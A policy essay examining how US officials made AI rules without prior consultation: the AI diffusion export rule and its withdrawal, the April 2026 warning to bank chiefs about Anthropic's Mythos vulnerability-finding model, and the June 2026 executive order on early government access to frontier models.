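Some objections were only about how the rule was made. In a statement on its blog, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that was "drafted in secret". The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, supported the government's security aims but worried that BIS had bypassed standard rulemaking. Publishing a draft earlier would have met these complaints even if BIS had then changed nothing.

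Nvidia, Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association also objected to the rule's purpose. They argued that limits on US sales would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Critics cited by Breaking Defense compared AI chips to drones, a market that Chinese makers arguably captured after the United States restricted its own exports. Oracle's Glueck (2025) wrote in *America Last?* that the technology industry fully shared the aim of beating China. That may be so, but the rule was supposed to work by limiting sales to third countries. Companies could have supplied sales figures to show how large the risk was, and officials might have raised the caps in response, but they could not have satisfied a company that wanted no caps.

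Consultation would have helped most with a smaller group of faults in design and drafting. The text reproduced in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) contains at least one apparent contradiction. One paragraph requires an exporter using the exception for allies to collect a certificate from the buyer and submit it to BIS before shipping. A later paragraph applies this requirement only to sales to buyers who receive a very large volume, equivalent to roughly 16,000 advanced chips. It also refers to a notification in a numbered paragraph that does not exist. An exporter with a modest order from Germany would not have known whether to submit the certificate. Comments on a draft routinely catch such mistakes.

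Cloud companies could have helped with the harder problem of controlling exports by their customers. If a customer based outside the favoured group rented chips to train a controlled model, BIS expected the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A company that failed to act could be an accomplice to an illegal export. Cloud companies knew how much of a customer's work they could see and how they could check the answer, which officials probably did not know.

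The way the rule grouped countries upset US allies. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, fell into the middle group, although they share a single market with the ten in the top group. The European Commission objected on the day the rule was published. US officials must have known that these countries were allies, so the grouping was deliberate. But they may have underestimated how strongly allies would object, which they would have learned from a few weeks of talks with the EU.

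Unlike commenters that wanted weaker controls, Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025 and asked BIS to reduce the number of chips that buyers in the middle group could order without a licence, because smugglers might exploit the allowance. BIS received this useful advice only after the rule was in force.

The companies that would suffer if someone stole a powerful model took almost no part in the public debate. BIS justified the controls partly by citing an intelligence assessment that AI could support powerful cyberattacks. Banks would be obvious targets, but no bank or insurer was prominent among the rule's supporters or critics, who argued mainly about chip sales. Bank security staff could have commented on the standards for storing model weights, which received far less attention than chip sales.

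### The case for acting first

Raimondo acknowledged on a call with reporters that "no rule is perfect", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025). She expected the next administration to change the rule after reading the comments. Sullivan said officials would have to adjust the controls as the technology changed. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended them at CSIS the day after publication. He said they were meant to stop China from building models that could threaten the United States and its allies, The National (2025) reported.

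This is a reasonable general argument for acting before consultation. If advance warning would let people defeat a rule, officials can publish it first, delay compliance, and correct mistakes during the delay. Affected companies can still comment on the published text.

But the argument depends on officials being willing and able to make the corrections. Once a government has announced a rule, it has to defend it, and any large change looks like an admission of failure. In this case, the officials who promised to listen left office a week later and could not bind their successors to consider the comments. The affected companies and governments might have wanted to keep the rule if they had helped shape it, but the officials had given them no part in doing so.

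Publishing for comment first also makes more sense for some provisions than for others. Companies can easily stockpile chips, so there was a case for announcing the caps without warning. Advance notice would not have undermined the security standards for data centres, because a company that improved its security early would have been doing what BIS wanted. BIS could have published those standards for comment months earlier and withheld the caps.

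### Withdrawal without a replacement

On 13 May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. It also said the rule would have damaged US diplomatic relations. On the same day BIS issued three guidance documents, which covered chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

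Commerce did not ask for comments on the withdrawal either. It announced the withdrawal in a press release, two days before the comment period on the original rule was due to end. A year later, in response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule but had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

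Companies therefore had to work out which parts still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the provisions that repeated earlier BIS guidance remained valid.

The administration at first planned to replace the rule through the ordinary process, in which the public can comment on a draft. In September 2025 its regulatory agenda listed a notice of proposed rulemaking, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). In August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share a reduced version with industry starting in September.

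### The November 2026 rule

BIS instead issued another interim final rule, which took effect on publication on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A company that had raised its concerns only with BIS may therefore not have reached the officials responsible for the rule.

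The new rule formally repeals most of the old one, including the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions. It keeps the exception for chip manufacturing. It also adds two main restrictions on chips:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of the chips used in the earlier example.
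- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying US company.

According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the restriction on data centres narrows a position BIS had held since 2009, when it advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster writes that the industry had not expected some of the changes, and advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across linked sites. BIS has again left these practical questions until after the rule is in force.

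### Did the rule fail for want of consultation?

The timing of the withdrawal counts against the idea that officials dropped the rule because companies told them about its faults. In that case, they would have had reason to wait two more days for the remaining comments, or to keep the rule and correct it. The administration also had no objection to publishing a rule before collecting comments, because it used the same procedure for the replacement.

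The withdrawal required a change of administration, since the officials who wrote the rule would hardly have abandoned it. But that doesn't fully explain the withdrawal, because export controls had support in both parties and senior Republicans had called for tighter limits on AI chips. In January 2025, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the rule would keep motivating Trump's officials. That forecast looked wrong in May 2025 and half right by November 2026, when the administration required licences for five countries that had been in Biden's middle group and restricted remote access by Chinese companies. The administration has so far not restored the worldwide caps or the control on weights.

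Opposition from powerful companies probably helped decide which parts of the rule were dropped. Nvidia had over 80% of the market for AI chips, according to Fortune (2025), so it stood to lose most from a cap on sales to most of the world. It praised Trump's first term in the same statement that attacked the rule, and Commerce later gave reasons similar to Nvidia's, saying the rule was too bureaucratic and threatened American innovation. However, an administration that wanted fewer rules for AI could have reached the same view without Nvidia. Chip companies also did not get everything they wanted. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, which suggests that the industry's political standing had changed.

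The exemption from court review may have added to the pressure on the new administration. Opponents of the diffusion rule had little chance of defeating it in court, so their best option was to persuade the incoming president's officials, who could stop enforcing it without finding a legal fault in it.

A lack of input was therefore probably a minor cause of the rule's withdrawal. Earlier consultation could have removed the contradictions in the text and given cloud companies duties they could carry out, but Nvidia would still have wanted to sell more chips. Politically, consultation might at most have moved more European allies into the top group, which would have taken away much of Commerce's diplomatic argument for withdrawing the rule.

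## The April 2026 meeting of US officials and bank chiefs

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of five large banks about a new AI model. They published nothing about the warning before or after, whereas BIS published its export rule and invited comments afterwards.

### The announcement and the meeting

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that day but withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had already briefed senior officials and some people in industry, according to a source in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

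Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the meeting, which took place at the Treasury's headquarters. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The heads of Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley came at short notice. Many were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, an advocacy group for the biggest banks. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend.

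Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning the failure of one could endanger the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the whole system. Without Powell, the meeting might have looked like part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve issued no account of the meeting, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed it on Fox News. He said that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers, but he did not say what the banks were supposed to do about them.

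### Why a model that finds software flaws matters to banks

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an attacker steal data or take control of a machine. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Until recently, few people had the skill to find one, so many flaws went unnoticed for years.

Mythos does much of this work by itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* that the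 company's previous model had found about 30 vulnerabilities in Firefox, while Mythos found almost 300.

Banks are exposed because they run a lot of old software, some of which its makers will soon stop supporting, and because they share many open-source programs and suppliers. Mythos can chain several minor flaws into one serious attack, so banks can no longer put off fixing the minor ones. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports that the model was finding hundreds to thousands of low- and moderate-risk flaws at banks that tested it. Banks had to repair some of them in days rather than the weeks they might previously have taken. Working that fast could mean taking systems offline more often, which would disrupt customers.

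The banks worried about the Federal Reserve's systems as well as their own. Banks send each other money instantly through the Fed's Fedwire system, which carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026 (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*). The few private alternatives could not handle all of that traffic if Fedwire failed.

### Who had the model

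Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It named eleven partners, mostly large technology and security firms such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and said it would publish a report on the lessons within 90 days.

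The table compares attendance at the meeting with access to the model. The information on access comes mainly from Reuters, which relied partly on unnamed sources.

| Group | At the meeting on 7 April? | Access to Mythos in April and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Invited but absent | Yes, as a named launch partner |
| Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Yes | Yes |
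| Wells Fargo | Yes | Not among the banks Reuters listed in mid-May |
| US community banks | No | None directly; large banks shared some findings |
| Insurers | No | None among the named partners |
| European and UK banks | No | None known on 20 April |

Most of the people who received the private warning therefore ran banks that could also use the model to protect themselves. Groups that had neither the warning nor access to the model had to rely on press reports, Anthropic's publications and whatever larger banks chose to share.

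Some of this inequality was reasonable. Each additional user adds a way for the model to reach criminals, and the largest banks could do the most damage to others if they failed. But officials could have warned many more people than Anthropic could safely give the model to, because people can be told to repair software faster without having access to Mythos.

Officials in other countries invited a somewhat wider group. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met major Canadian banks and financial firms three days later. Bloomberg also cited a report that the Bank of England would meet insurance executives as well as bankers. Insurers had reason to attend such a meeting because they sell cover against cyberattacks and would pay part of the losses.

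### What the other groups asked for

Banks without Mythos mainly wanted access to it. Some questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage, and a source expected the matter to be raised with the Treasury, according to Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement. Deutsche Bank head Christian Sewing said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit access for now.

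Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the British banks seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (O'Donoghue, 2026). On 16 April, Anthropic's head for the region said UK financial institutions would get access within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Ten days later, Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026) described access for European and UK banks as still to come.

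Anthropic gave another 150 or so organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos on 2 June. The US government then ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos altogether from 12 June to 1 July. FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians 'ballistic missiles'* reports that Japan's largest banks had gained access by July, while many European and UK banks still lacked it. An executive at Starling Bank said that the main banks in Britain with access were local operations of US lenders. The suspension gave foreign banks another reason to worry about relying on a US company for their defence, though it cannot explain why the April promise was not kept on time.

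Community banks wanted a say in policy as well as help with security. Their trade body, the ICBA, said on 15 April that it had contacted Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House. It also set up a task force of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that by August community bank executives were asking for regulatory standards to cover the added risk from their suppliers' use of AI.

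Suppliers matter so much because most community banks run on "core" software from three companies: Fiserv, FIS and Jack Henry. A small bank could not do much with Mythos even if it could afford the model and the computing power, because the supplier owns most of the code that needs checking. FIS later joined Glasswing and began scanning its own systems with a newer version, Mythos 5. Jack Henry chose Google's security tools instead (Jack Henry, 2026). Jack Henry serves about 7,400 community banks and credit unions, so one supplier's repairs can protect thousands of institutions.

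Anthropic's selection criteria also favoured suppliers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the company's partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No community bank comes close to that number, but a company that supplies thousands of them might.

This indirect protection still leaves small banks dependent on what their suppliers tell them. Revell (2026), in *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations*, points out that regulators hold banks responsible for their suppliers' problems, and that customers blame the bank when the core system fails. Revell wants community banks to buy their own AI licences and build more tools themselves. That might reduce their dependence slightly, but Revell accepts that they would still need a supplier to process transactions. Standards for suppliers, which the executives in Ni's article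 want, would address the problem more directly.

By October Anthropic had replaced Glasswing's invitations with a three-tier access programme that security teams could apply to join. Small and foreign banks could then at least request access through a published process.

### Three kinds of legal exposure

Lawyers soon asked what the five banks now had to do. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Cornell Law School master's student Ovais Rehman Shah argues that an official warning can create legal duties even if officials write nothing down. Shah adds that a bank without a written record may struggle to show later what the warning required. Three bodies of law could apply if one of the banks suffered a serious attack.

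The first is the law on directors' duties in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Under two court decisions, *Caremark* and *Marchand*, a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks and must act on warning signs. Shareholders can sue directors personally for persistently failing to do so. No court has decided whether a private warning from the Treasury secretary and the Fed chair counts as such a sign.

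The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 cybersecurity rule requires listed companies to disclose material cyber risks and explain how their boards oversee them. After an attack, investors could claim that a bank's filings left out something its chief executive had learned at the Treasury. Without a record of the meeting, the bank's lawyers would find it harder to decide whether to change its filings, or to show later that they had considered doing so.

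The third source of exposure Shah identifies is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide*, a case against a hotel company, a court allowed the Commission to use this section against poor data security. Shah interprets the test in that case as whether a firm's security was reasonable given what it knew. A bank that had heard a warning in person knew more than other firms, so the same weakness might be harder to excuse.

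The argument is weakest on this last point because Section 5 excludes banks from the Commission's powers. The Commission could not sue Citibank over its security, although bank regulators can enforce the same prohibition on unfair practices and private plaintiffs might use the same reasoning. The claim against directors is more plausible but very hard to win, since shareholders must show bad faith.

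A missing record does not always hurt the bank, because the people suing normally have to prove their case and would also lack evidence of what Bessent and Powell said. The bank can also write its own note of the meeting, although a court may give less weight to one party's version.

Shah is more convincing about the confusion that followed. Eight days after the meeting, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) advised companies on how to respond. It recommended faster repairs, closer checks on suppliers, tighter access controls and better detection of intruders, and noted that none of these measures was new. The advice was sound, but it came from a law firm relying on news reports about the meeting's purpose, not from the officials who had given the warning.

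### A procedure for the next meeting

Shah wants financial regulators and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to issue joint guidance for future meetings of this kind. It would have four parts:

1. **When to call a meeting.** Officials would look for a credible assessment that a model is much better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that it works on software banks actually use, and a finding that ordinary supervision is not enough. They could still call a meeting in other circumstances.
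2. **Who must come.** Chief executives would attend in person. The list would include systemically important banks, other financial institutions that the government has designated as systemically important, and major energy and healthcare organisations.
3. **What officials must write.** They would send attendees a confidential written summary within a set time.
4. **What attendees must do.** Each would pass the summary to the board's risk committee, document its response and include the findings in its regular assessments of cyber risk.

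Shah draws on two earlier cases. In 2021, US bank regulators adopted a formal rule on reporting cyber incidents after years of informal coordination. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline that same year, the government issued emergency security directives to pipeline companies and had to revise them over the next two years.

The written summary is the best part of the proposal. It would take little effort and would give every attendee the same account. But Shah relies on the bank examination privilege to keep the summary private. This privilege, which protects confidential exchanges between banks and their supervisors, belongs to the regulator, and a bank usually needs permission to use such documents in court. A bank might therefore be unable to show a judge a record that could prove its case.

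The list of attendees is too narrow. It leaves out community banks and the three companies that supply their core software, and it would include an insurer only if the government had designated it systemically important. Regulators would also issue the guidance without notice and comment, so the excluded groups would have no formal chance to object. Officials could fix much of this by sending trade bodies such as the ICBA a version of the summary without the sensitive details.

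### The case for secrecy

Officials have good reasons to hold some meetings in private. Banks will not describe their weak points in published minutes or in a public docket. News of an emergency meeting could also frighten depositors. Officials can arrange a closed meeting in hours, rather than the weeks a public consultation takes.

Shah considers a narrower objection to keeping written records at all. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand them, and a record can turn an informal remark into something like a precedent that limits what supervisors may do later. Banks have similar fears. Pape (2026) reports in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* that a cybersecurity lawyer warned in July that banks could face regulators or lawsuits if they reported flaws to the new Treasury-led clearinghouse.

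Shah replies that officials had already given up much of their freedom by calling the meeting. The chief executives knew they had received an important message, and their lawyers would interpret it whether or not officials wrote it down. By writing nothing, officials only lost the chance to correct those interpretations.

The general warning was not secret, because Anthropic announced on the day of the meeting that Mythos could find serious flaws in every major operating system. The press reported the meeting within days, and Hassett confirmed it on television. Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks* reports that in early May Bessent told the public to be concerned about such attacks. Any discussion of a particular bank's weaknesses on 7 April deserved protection, but officials could have shared the rest with every bank and insurer in the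 country.

For many flaws that nobody had yet repaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can use the hash to check that the description has not changed. Officials could similarly write a full record of the meeting at the time, publish the date and the list of attendees, and release the rest when the danger has passed.

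### Warned or consulted?

Officials warn a firm when they tell it about a danger, and consult it when they ask for its views before making a decision and are willing to change that decision in response. How much the meeting counts as participation in policymaking depends partly on whether officials consulted the banks or only warned them.

The available evidence suggests that the meeting was a warning. Hassett and the unnamed sources all say that Bessent and Powell explained the risks. No one has reported that they showed the banks a draft policy or asked them to choose between options. The short notice also left the chief executives little time to collect evidence from their security teams.

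Officials still had questions that the banks could have helped answer. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Banks could have told officials which systems would take longest to repair, which shared suppliers needed the model first and how much disruption customers could tolerate. Some of this may have come up at the meeting on 7 April, but people who did not attend cannot check.

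Banks did influence officials through other conversations. Mueller reports that Bessent became more active in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could threaten critical infrastructure, including the Fed's payment systems. Bessent then helped shape the June executive order on advanced AI. In May Amodei said that Bessent was getting "very good advice from people across the banks and financial services". Mueller's sources are unnamed, and Amodei was praising an official whose government could restrict his company's products, so neither account is strong evidence alone. Together they suggest that large banks had a channel to the Treasury and used it more in other conversations than at the April meeting.

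The warning also led to little formal follow-up at first. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that by late May the European Central Bank had told banks to speed up their repairs, while US regulators had set no formal expectations. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to Bessent on 3 June that officials had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" and asked Anthropic for access to the model.

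Warren opposes the administration's banking policy, but she identified a real tension in her letter. Regulators had proposed a rule that would let examiners act on a bank's practices only if those practices were likely to cause material financial harm, not just capable of causing it. A flaw that no attacker has yet used may not meet that test. Warren also noted that CISA had lost almost a third of its staff. Large banks can act on a verbal warning without an examiner's oversight, but a small bank that received no warning would have needed examiners and CISA's advice much more.

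### Who pays for the defence

By the end of 2026 banks were complaining about the cost of defending themselves. At an event in November, Dimon compared using frontier models for cyber defence to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which the heads of two other large banks privately expressed similar anger. One chief executive said the bank had moved to cheaper models for almost everything except fixing weaknesses that the leading AI companies had exposed. An executive at a large US bank expected the upgrades to cost more than AI would save through higher productivity.

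Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's best widely available model at the time.

Dimon's comparison is only partly fair. AI companies built the tools that make old software flaws easy to find, and they now sell the means of repairing them. But they did not put a 27-year-old flaw into OpenBSD, and banks had postponed replacing old systems long before Mythos. Amodei answered that delaying Mythos to allow more defensive work had been "pro-safety and commercially costly". Both points can be true, since Anthropic gave up early sales of the model but still gained customers who felt they had to buy it.

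The largest figure in the dispute is Boston Consulting Group's estimate that banks worldwide could have to spend $25 billion if they had to rebuild their systems quickly to use new encryption, compared with about $12 billion for an orderly transition. The move became more urgent after AI companies reported weaknesses in existing encryption methods. The estimate does not measure what banks spent on repairing the flaws that Mythos found.

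Large banks can probably absorb these costs, and JPMorgan at least began with a share of Anthropic's free credits. Community banks will mostly pay through their suppliers' fees, and they have little power to negotiate because three companies dominate the market. Dimon's call for cheaper protection from AI companies does not cover their position, since a community bank may first need its supplier to tell it what the model found. A government that consulted banks on the price of defence would therefore need to hear from community banks too.

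## The June 2026 US executive order on advanced AI

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Bessent and Powell warned the bank chiefs, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. He told agencies to help community banks get AI security tools, to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and to design a scheme through which developers could show the government a new model early. The White House published no draft, but one leaked in May, so anyone can compare it with the signed text.

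### The cancelled signing

The White House reportedly shared a draft with private-sector representatives late on Tuesday 19 May (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon, then called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

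Trump explained to reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it might get in the way of the US lead over China. The accounts of who changed his mind rely on unnamed sources. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI and crypto czar, all talked to Trump on Wednesday night or the next morning. Neither company gave Axios an immediate reply when asked about this.

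Semafor goes further, reporting that the three persuaded the White House to stop. Its sources say the three succeeded by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who also wanted faster AI development. An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein blamed Sacks, who had called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody".

The evidence that these conversations took place is stronger than the evidence that they caused the cancellation. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", which would mean he needed little persuading. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico report with another explanation, that top chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. Sacks reportedly told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China,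 and that a voluntary scheme might later become mandatory. Trump's public reason resembles the second argument, but the administration had made AI dominance its aim long before Sacks called.

The industry was also divided. OpenAI supported the order, according to one person who spoke to Semafor. Outside the industry, Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to Trump shortly before the planned signing. They urged him to sign the order and wanted the government to go further and require tests of advanced models.

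If the reported dates are right, companies received the draft less than two days before the planned signing. That left no time to send detailed objections through officials, so the obvious option for a company that disliked the text was to call the president, if it had that access.

### What changed between the draft and the order

Gizmodo published the leaked draft in full. The table compares it with the signed text, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

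| Provision | Leaked draft, May 2026 | Signed order, 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the government | Up to 90 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days |
| Test for a "covered frontier model" | Classified; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials | Same |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developers can work with the government to select them | Same |
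| Mandatory licensing | Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises it | Same |
| Commerce Department | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
| Small operators of critical infrastructure | Agencies help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | The Treasury forms it within 30 days | Same |
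| Criminal law | Prosecutors give priority to AI-enabled hacking | Same |

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the signed order nearly identical to the version shelved earlier. The two differ only in the review period, the commerce secretary's role, and a few small changes of wording.

Reports often misdescribe the 30 days. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* describes them as the period before a model's public release, but under the order they are the period before the model's release to trusted partners. If a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 September, the order lets the government have it from early August, whereas the draft would have allowed this from early June. The public might not get the model until much later than September.

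The shorter period could therefore help banks as well as developers. A bank that qualifies as a trusted partner might get a model up to two months sooner and start repairing its systems earlier. But the government has less time to find out what the model can do before others have it.

Both figures are maximums, and a developer can offer less time or none. SiliconANGLE describes the version companies saw on 19 May as asking for *at least* 90 days, which would have been much more demanding. Either SiliconANGLE's wording was loose or officials softened the text before it leaked.

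The NSA's test matters more than the number of days, because it determines which models the scheme covers. The EU and California set their thresholds by the amount of computing used in training, which developers can calculate themselves. The US test measures a model's skill at cyberattacks. This is closer to what banks worry about, since a small, cheap model could qualify if it finds flaws well. But the government keeps the test secret, so developers of capable models should expect to ask officials whether a model qualifies, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

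Secrecy makes sense because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities officials fear most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But it also means few outsiders can tell officials when the test is wrong. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not mention banks, whose security staff could say whether the test resembles an attack on a real payment system.

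The order does not define "trusted partner." Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos. Officials can now help a developer choose, but the order does not require them to publish the criteria or the names, or to hear from anyone they leave out.

The clause on mandatory licensing was already in the draft, in the same words, so the callers did not bring it about. It says only that the section on frontier models does not "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still create one, and a later president could replace the whole order.

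The shorter review period is the only change with a visible link to an industry request. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, calls the result a "minor win" for the technology industry. He thinks Sacks gained little beyond a delay, because Trump signed practically the same document 12 days later. That seems right, although cutting the review period by two-thirds matters a good deal to a company racing its competitors.

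### The argument against policy by phone call

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both teach law, published their criticism on 26 May, when it looked as if the order might be abandoned. They make two main points.

First, they argue that the draft was close to the least a government could do if it took the risks of frontier AI seriously. Most of it was about protecting the government's own computers. Developers could choose whether to participate, and the drafters had expressly disclaimed any licensing power. They conclude that if even this draft could not survive, the administration would accept nothing stronger than voluntary cooperation, which should have been the minimum.

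Frazier and Rozenshtein's second point is that the White House had no reliable way to work through disagreements over frontier AI, so policy depended on whoever had spoken to the president last. They think this harms the industry too. Without an order, officials would still get access to models, but through private arrangements whose terms changed from case to case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Companies unsure about the risks of new models might delay using them. After a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under pressure would write rules in a hurry and probably go too far. Frazier and Rozenshtein therefore want Congress to provide stable rules.

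Frazier had an interest in the outcome, having earlier proposed a similar testing period with Ball. The signing a week later also undercuts their first point, since the modest order was signed after all. But it strengthens their second point, because Trump rejected a text and then signed almost the same one, and the public record does not explain why he accepted 30 days but not 90.

The problem with these calls was that people who disagreed, including the officials who had written the draft, could not respond, not that company heads gave the president their opinions. If Sacks told Trump that developers already cooperated, a bank with a chance to respond could have said that most banks still had no access to Mythos. Large banks are poorly placed to complain about private access to officials, though, because they reportedly helped persuade Bessent to take up the issue, also in conversations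 that left no public record.

### The case against the draft

The draft's opponents had better arguments than how they won suggests, and Frazier and Rozenshtein concede several of them. A developer that waited 90 days would release its model later than a rival that did not take part. Someone could sincerely believe that early government access would add too little security to justify slowing down US companies, especially since leading developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models.

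The center might also have been unable to keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, officials could have had all six to review at once. A technology industry source told Axios that developers did not know whether sharing a model with the US government would prevent them from giving it to allied governments for their own safety tests.

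The most serious objection is that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory without a change in the law. Officials decide in secret which models are covered and help choose who gets them first. They also award government contracts, so a developer could fear that refusing to take part would hurt its other dealings with the government. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics liked the signed order's rejection of licensing but told American Banker that the process could still become a de facto gatekeeper that favours established companies. Stout also worried that officials might use it to pressure developers over lawful content or delay tools that defenders need. MLex's *NetChoice warns future presidents could distort Trump cyber AI order* (2026) reports a similar fear from a trade association for online businesses, which trusted Trump, but not his successors, to keep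 the order light.

Two events give this objection some support. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models. In June, before the voluntary framework was due, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos. A developer that saw this may not feel free to decline an invitation from the NSA. But both actions show that officials can pressure developers without any framework, so cancelling the executive order would not have removed the danger. Publishing a procedure that limits what officials may ask for would have reduced it more.

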